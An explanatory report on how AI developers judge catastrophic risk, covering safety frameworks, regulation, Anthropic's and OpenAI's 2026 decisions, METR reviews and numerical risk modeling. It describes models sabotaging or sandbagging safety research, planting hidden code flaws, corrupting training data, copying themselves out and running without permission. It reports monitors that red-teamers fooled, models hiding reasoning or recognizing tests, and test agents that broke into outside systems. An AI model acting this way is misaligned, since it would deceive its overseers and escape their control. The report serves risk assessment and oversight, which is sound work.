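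OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival's model has the capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Other companies take competitors into account less directly. Google DeepMind treats its protections partly as recommendations for the industry and has said its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta reserved its most serious rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that did no more than existing ones might not receive it. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including models anyone can download.

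The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. They may also drive away legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the classifiers wrongly block. But this argument depends on the rival's model being an equally good substitute and staying available. If the rival fixes its safeguards a month later, the company that relaxed its own becomes the easy target. A second poorly protected model also gives attackers another chance to find a jailbreak that works. And if every company may go slightly below the previous standard, the industry can end up far below where it started. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows that process but does not prevent it, because a third company could lower its safeguards after OpenAI does.

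Anthropic's policy has commitments that become stricter in some competitive situations. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
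| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The first two also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies' private work. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment.

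### What Anthropic changed about pausing

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", regardless of what competitors did. The policy gave no number for an acceptable level, but it required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell short of the standard it had set.

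Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that promise with the separate plans and recommendations described above. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

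Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with goals for security, safeguards and research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that missing a goal would, in the company's words, "reflect poorly" on it, but that the goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic's argument shows that an unconditional pause could make the world less safe in some circumstances, but not that those circumstances will be common or that the company can recognize them without bias. Every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. An unconditional promise to pause also gives other companies more reason to trust that restraint will be mutual than a promise conditional on their behavior does. But a company that cannot keep a strict promise under pressure may do more damage by breaking it than by honestly making a weaker one.

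In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) added wording to its policy to make clear that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought appropriate. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for slowing down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company may therefore be more cautious than its framework requires, but outsiders cannot rely on this.

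### What the law requires

Two laws now make these frameworks more than voluntary promises. Neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code, every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

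For each risk, a signatory must set *acceptance criteria* before deciding whether to proceed. These are normally tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Adding probability estimates is optional. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for gaps in its testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must take steps to make the risk acceptable before going ahead, which can mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

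This is a firmer rule than most companies had written for themselves, because a signatory may not proceed with a risk it judges unacceptable. But the company proposes both the criteria and the evidence, much as a reactor applicant now can under Part 53 in the United States. The Code's strictness will depend on how closely the EU's AI Office examines the frameworks it receives. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

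California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

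That definition specifies the size of the harm but not its frequency, whereas HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people specifies both. Under SB 53, two companies could agree that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to such an incident but disagree about whether that risk was "material".

The law mainly requires openness. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and judge their safeguards, and they must follow it. They must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. They do not need the state's approval to release a model. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their wording vague,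 because specific promises are easier to break.

SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than some companies do. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than 100 times the figure in SB 53. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its main policy and addresses the legal definition in a separate compliance document. State officials may therefore enforce a different framework from the one the public knows best.

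### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI compared all twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how it finds, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions. They recorded their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the framework.

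Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
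| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept. The researchers wanted this stated as a probability and a severity, but found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also had almost no commitment to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

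The scores measure what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgment. The scoring criteria are open to dispute too, because they come from an earlier SaferAI paper that treats an explicit risk tolerance as part of good practice. A company that chose capability thresholds because it distrusted probability estimates would lose points. But the researchers would also have accepted measurable conditions without numbers, and they seldom found those either.

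The ranking is also partly out of date. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that had earned the top score. The new version requires fuller risk reports but drops the unconditional commitment to keep risks acceptable, so it could score higher or lower than the old one.

Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best existing practice. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI are still developing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. A company could appoint an auditor or a risk officer now, before it knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

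## How have AI companies judged catastrophic risk in recent release decisions?

The frontier AI frameworks don't define words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable", so a company's decisions about particular models are the best evidence of how much risk it accepts. In 2026 Anthropic published two long assessments of the risk from its models, rated that risk in words, and kept its strongest model for internal use. OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, and later stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

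In this section, a catastrophe is the worst outcome described in each company's framework. For Anthropic, this is a threat to human existence or global stability, and for OpenAI, it is thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Anthropic's February ratings

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered all of the company's models but focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The company rated four threats.

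| Threat | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model uses its access inside an organization to sabotage systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic found no consistent dangerous goals in the model, and it monitors internal use |
| Models automate research so fast that the balance of power shifts or people lose control | Very low | The model was far from able to automate research fully |
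| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers, checks on exempt users and security protect the stronger models |
| Better-resourced teams make new weapons worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model could not yet give such teams significant help |

For automated research and new weapons, the ratings depended mostly on what the model could not do. The main precaution Anthropic listed for both was to keep checking its models' abilities.

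Anthropic concluded that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It argued that staying in business at the frontier lets it steer AI toward especially useful purposes, show that safety practices are workable, and tell the world what it learns.

An outsider cannot check that conclusion, because the summary of findings gives no probability for any rating and no time period. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If "very low" means a chance of 1 in a million a year, the expected loss is ten deaths a year, and the benefits of an AI company could easily outweigh that. If it means 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year. Medicine regulators also weigh benefits against harms without a formula, but unlike AI companies, they do not sell the products they assess.

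The one figure Anthropic put on the sabotage threat measures severity. The company was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, for example from 1 in 1,000 to at least 1.5 in 1,000. The February rating describes how likely such sabotage is, but without a number.

Some of the company's staff give much higher figures for AI as a whole. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. His estimate included future models from every developer, so it is compatible with a "low" rating. But if "low" meant a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in each six-month reporting period, the chance over ten years would be 9.5%, the same as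 for the product team's 20 releases.

### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covers events up to July 15. It widens the sabotage threat to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and gives a more formal argument about that threat for Mythos 5, a released model, and Model 2, an internal one.

*Misalignment* here means thinking inside a model that could influence its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood that thinking would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for its models. It does not include honest mistakes.

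Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nothing prevents. It divides most of that risk according to the type of misalignment:

- *Known* misalignment is a kind the company has reason to think exists.
- *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, so testing should normally reveal it.
- *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

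The risk from each type is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated,

and the three products add up to the total. Anthropic deals separately with misalignment that someone engineers deliberately and with routes to disaster that it has not listed.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method. Harm is measured in catastrophes, so 0.1 means a one in ten chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

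| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Total | | | | 0.00007 |

The total is about 1 in 14,000. Most of it comes from the type least likely to exist, because that type would do the most harm and be the hardest to stop.

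Anthropic's own argument uses verbal estimates instead of the numbers in this table. The company claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It also claims that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment.

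Likelihoods expressed in words are difficult to multiply. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, then 40% of the harm gets through, but if it means 90%, only 10% does. Two or three such choices can change the total by a factor of 100. The method still helps reviewers find the part of the argument they disagree with.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Mowshowitz accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, which is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the inputs. He also rejects the claim about pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic would have failed to detect it, so he thinks the company would probably have failed to mitigate it too.

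### The claim that supports the others

Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. These are the abilities a model would need to deliberately get around the company's oversight, such as planning without writing the plan down, hiding the purpose of an action, or misbehaving only when nobody is likely to notice.

A lack of evidence of serious misalignment is a good sign that there is none if models cannot hide what they are doing, but a much weaker sign if they can. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim that models cannot hide what they are doing were false.

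Suppose, using the invented figures, that models do have strong covert capabilities. The probability of unknown pervasive misalignment might then be 0.02 instead of 0.001, and 90% of the harm from both unknown types might get past the safeguards. The total risk would rise from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 530. Even a 5% chance that models have these capabilities would more than double the overall estimate, to about 1 in 6,200.

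The best outside evidence for the claim comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving model and attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately. Because current models have to do much of their planning in writing, METR concluded that they would find such an attack very hard.

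That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their real reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded this way may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable instead of its real reasoning. He also doubts the tests behind the claim, because a model that can hide its abilities might recognize a test and hide them during it.

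For known and context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably have to try many times, that some attempts would happen where the company is monitoring, and that the company would need to catch only one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of detection, the company would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one in 150. But the attempts would not be independent if the model could tell where the monitors were. Detection also has to come in time, so Anthropic separately treats irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

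In 2026, Anthropic was slow to detect that some of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites Anthropic's own account that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. The company began the search that found it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The models were not hiding anything, so the delay is evidence of weak monitoring rather than covert capabilities.

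### Why "very low" became "low"

After February, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Opus 4.6, and judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

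The change mainly reflects doubt about the argument. According to Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic thought its claims together supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Choosing the higher rating was sensible, because the incidents were evidence that some of Anthropic's assumptions about monitoring were wrong.

He also points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it could not have been rated "very low" in any case.

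Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Even the wording for a single model has varied. Anthropic says that alignment risk "remains" low in one version of the system card for Mythos 5, the document describing the model's tests, and that it "remains" very low in an otherwise identical passage in another version.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible." The August report also revised that rating to be less favorable, after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

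Contractors are probably easier to identify than members of the public, so the gap may have added little danger. But the February rating was an estimate of the risk that remained with safeguards in place, and one of those safeguards was partly missing. An aircraft certifier would treat this as a hidden failure and ask how often someone checks the backup.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for the threat from new weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. The August report describes a reworded threshold based on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

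### METR's three reviews

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026. Each time, it agreed with the company's risk rating but found problems with the argument for it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research, with access to some additional non-public material from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's size, the framing of its questions and the narrow choice of answers, and noted that in its own research it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

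METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research. A model could speed up that research substantially, and add to the danger, long before it could do all the work itself.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, since Opus 4.6 came out, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research by itself in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated such a field. This is reasonable evidence about a model already in wide use, but it came too late to inform the decision to release it.

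In October METR reviewed the August section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

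Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

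How long a low rating lasts depends on which of these explanations is right. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but if the risk is low because models can't yet cause a catastrophe, the rating could be wrong for the next model. METR also pointed to models' limited capabilities in May, and its June test of Anthropic's monitors found that these limits accounted for much of the protection. A sudden jump in capability would undermine all three findings, so they support each other less than independent arguments would.

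The November review covered automated research again, this time with much better access. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although the company had said they had not.

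Both conclusions can be true, because a warning threshold should be crossed well before a catastrophe is likely. The disagreement still matters because Anthropic's plans become stricter once its models cross the threshold. Anthropic had said it was less confident about this judgment than in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvement, because the models had reached the top of the scale.

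METR could publish its main conclusions freely but not all of its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

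That reason for redaction is credible, since a rival could copy a successful method for speeding up research. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the point where it came closest to contradicting Anthropic. Anthropic also decided what METR could see, and METR cannot withhold approval until it gets the evidence, as a nuclear regulator can with a license. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so when the report came out.

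### Keeping Model 2 inside the company

In mid-July, the public could not use Anthropic's most capable model, which the company called Model 2. Anthropic wrote in August that it had no current plans to release the model. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains for internal use.

Mowshowitz compares the scores Anthropic published for Model 2 and Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a broad index of capability, or about a month of normal progress. It was much better at the work Anthropic wanted it for, scoring 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic used both models heavily for coding, for generating data and as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

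A company that keeps a model internal removes the danger that a member of the public will use it to make a weapon. It does not remove most of the dangers in Anthropic's misalignment section. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. It does safety research badly on purpose.
2. It undermines particular safety projects.
3. It plants hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models.
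4. It corrupts the data used to train future models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and runs there.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The first six can happen at Anthropic without any public release. The company claims that outside use is less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm, at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or thinks might appear in narrow circumstances. The versions of a model that outsiders use normally can't edit Anthropic's training code or access its model weights.

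Using a model internally is also a release decision, and it usually comes first. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 within the company before selling it, as it had with its other frontier models. A safety review held just before public release may therefore come weeks or months after the model began writing the company's code.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models, and the company has a review process before internal deployment. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

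There are good reasons for flexibility at the research stage. Developers have to run a model to learn what it can do, and they may train many versions that never become products. Requiring a full safety case for each version would be slow and might teach them little. These reasons are weaker for a model like Model 2, which employees used heavily every day.

Outside evaluators have begun to examine how AI companies use their models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. Because the assessment covered a period instead of a launch, it could include unreleased models.

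### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had *Critical* cybersecurity capabilities, Axios reported. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with Critical capabilities could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

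"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. Roger Boisjoly complained that NASA had reversed this burden the night before the Challenger launch. The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that even a harmless model may fail if the tests are too weak to show that it is harmless. But a delay of a few weeks is minor compared with releasing a tool that can break into critical systems.

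If Anthropic had applied the same standard to automated research, it would have treated its models as having crossed the threshold, because METR found that they plausibly had. The two companies also weighed cybersecurity differently. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic did not include it among the main threats in its August report, apparently because it did not consider cybersecurity catastrophic enough on its own. Astra could therefore have been Critical under OpenAI's rules without fitting any of the threats Anthropic rated.

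In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

One of the added safeguards was wider monitoring. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used in July to watch its internal agents. Their October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found that an agent could avoid the system in several ways. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every such training run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra.

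OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November despite the Critical rating. It thus accepted a Critical capability with safeguards around it. Whether that was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI has not expressed the remaining risk as a probability.

### The September pause and the move to safety cases

From September 20 until October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI was not about to release that model, so a rule that applied only to public launches would not have covered the incident.

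OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they help only if someone has already noticed the problem. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incident. Cutting internet access is probably the more valuable change, because it limits what a model can do before anyone notices. It also resembles the physical margins that scientists prefer when they distrust their probabilities, but it would fail if a model found a way around the barrier.

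The pause is weak evidence about how much risk OpenAI will accept, because it was short and the company could fix the immediate cause by changing its own systems. A harder test would be a danger that nobody knew how to fix while a competitor was close to releasing a similar model. Still, OpenAI did not treat the near miss as a success. It gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable projects after an incident with limited consequences.

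In September, OpenAI said it aspired to use safety cases for large-scale training. By November it had introduced these arguments and required a review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. Anthropic's August argument has much of the structure of a safety case, with numbered claims and evidence for each.

A safety case for a model in training has to cover abilities the model does not have yet. A reactor engineer knows the design in advance, but an AI developer finds out what it has built partly by training it. A case written before training therefore has to rely on containment that would hold even if the model turned out stronger than expected. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models were safe mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and a developer cannot count on the next model having the same limits before training it.

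## Should AI developers be held to a numerical risk limit?

A numerical limit would cap the chance that an AI developer's work causes a given harm, much as nuclear safety goals cap the frequency of core damage. No frontier developer has to meet such a limit today. In this section, a catastrophe is an event that AI helps cause and that kills at least 100 people, with human extinction as the worst case. Some forecasts and models below cover other harms, such as financial losses.

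### The case for a limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are sounder in principle than capability thresholds because they measure harm, which is what the public cares about. A model with a dangerous ability may still add little risk if nobody who would misuse it has access. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare different dangers. If $50 million would prevent five expected deaths a year through better classifiers or 20 through better security, the company should start with security. Capability thresholds set separately for each danger would not allow that comparison.

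A numerical risk limit is harder to rationalize away when it is set in advance. Such a limit also leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that requires particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. AI also has so many uses that a limit has to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues think the case for a limit is strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps toward a catastrophe, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing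 it, to make it harder to produce a conveniently low total.

Their compromise is to use risk limits to help decide where capability thresholds should go, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people, and analysts expect 50 groups a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than

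10⁻⁴ ÷ 50 = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or 2 in a million. The company would work out how skilled a model must be to give that much help, and require stronger safeguards from that point.

No trial could measure an effect this small. By the rule of three, excluding a 2-in-a-million chance of success would take 1.5 million attempts, all of them failures. Analysts would have to reason from the separate steps of an attack, so the compromise still relies on an uncertain estimate, but one made earlier. That is an improvement, because no launch date depends on the estimate at that stage and outsiders have time to challenge it.

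For now, Koessler and colleagues would not base a decision on a risk estimate alone. An estimate above the limit could instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

### What has changed since 2024

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, three frontier companies had published capability thresholds. By December 2025, twelve had published safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice now tells companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define that term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods qualify.

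Capability tests, the alternative to risk estimates, have also become less informative. Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds partly because these tests were much less uncertain than risk estimates. Since then, models have reached the top of the scale on many tests, including Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research. Participants in the workshop also worried that models can tell when someone is testing them. These problems strengthen the case for estimating risk directly, but they don't make the estimates more reliable.

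### Building an estimate from steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted probabilistic risk assessment to the misuse of AI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Divide it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
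3. Estimate each of these without AI, using past cases where possible.
4. Choose a test of AI ability that is relevant to each one.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if the attackers had a model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

In the fifth step, the experts answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A computer then draws a value for each input from these ranges, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals.

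Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. These are the estimates without AI for the stages that can fail.

| Stage | Chance of success, given the earlier stages |
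|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in public-facing software | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the important systems | 85% |
| Spread to them | 65% |
| Collect sensitive data | 90% |
| Keep control of the malicious software | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplying the nine figures gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With ten groups making 200 attempts each, and an average loss of about $0.8 million per success, the expected damage is

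10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The researchers then estimated the damage if the groups had full use of the best AI models of autumn 2025. For this step they used five simulated experts, which were language models prompted to act as cybersecurity specialists. The most likely number of groups rose from 10 to 12, and the most likely number of attempts from 200 to 215. Multiplying the most likely value of every input gives about $260 million, but the simulation's most likely total was $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The two figures differ because the inputs' ranges are wide and lopsided, so the method uses simulation instead of one multiplication.

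Under a limit of $500 million a year, this scenario would pass on its most likely value and fail on its 95th percentile.

The estimates also depended on who made them. Nine human experts assessed the same scenario, and the increase in total risk they attributed to AI was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. One human expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

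The method may also underestimate the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges cover uncertainty about the average loss, not the full spread of possible losses. They also don't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be five or 15, each group makes one attempt, and the success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If the number of groups and the success rate are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.06, or 0.6. If the higher success rate always comes with the larger number of groups, the expected number is 0.8, a third higher.

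Analysts can check a ransomware model against reported ransom payments. Murray and colleagues extended their estimate to all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. No such record exists for an AI-assisted pandemic, and even 30 years without a comparable attack would only exclude a rate above about 10% a year. For now, the method therefore cannot show that the risk of a rare catastrophe is below a strict limit, and it is most useful for finding which stages matter most and where experts disagree.

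### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters can also estimate the total risk directly, without modeling each path to disaster. Experts in one survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

These figures estimate different things. The surveyed experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by a set date. Amodei gave no date, and his phrase could cover outcomes that kill few people, such as a lasting loss of political freedom. The figures therefore don't show that he thinks a mass-death event is 12 times as likely as the experts do.

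Estimates still differ widely when people answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

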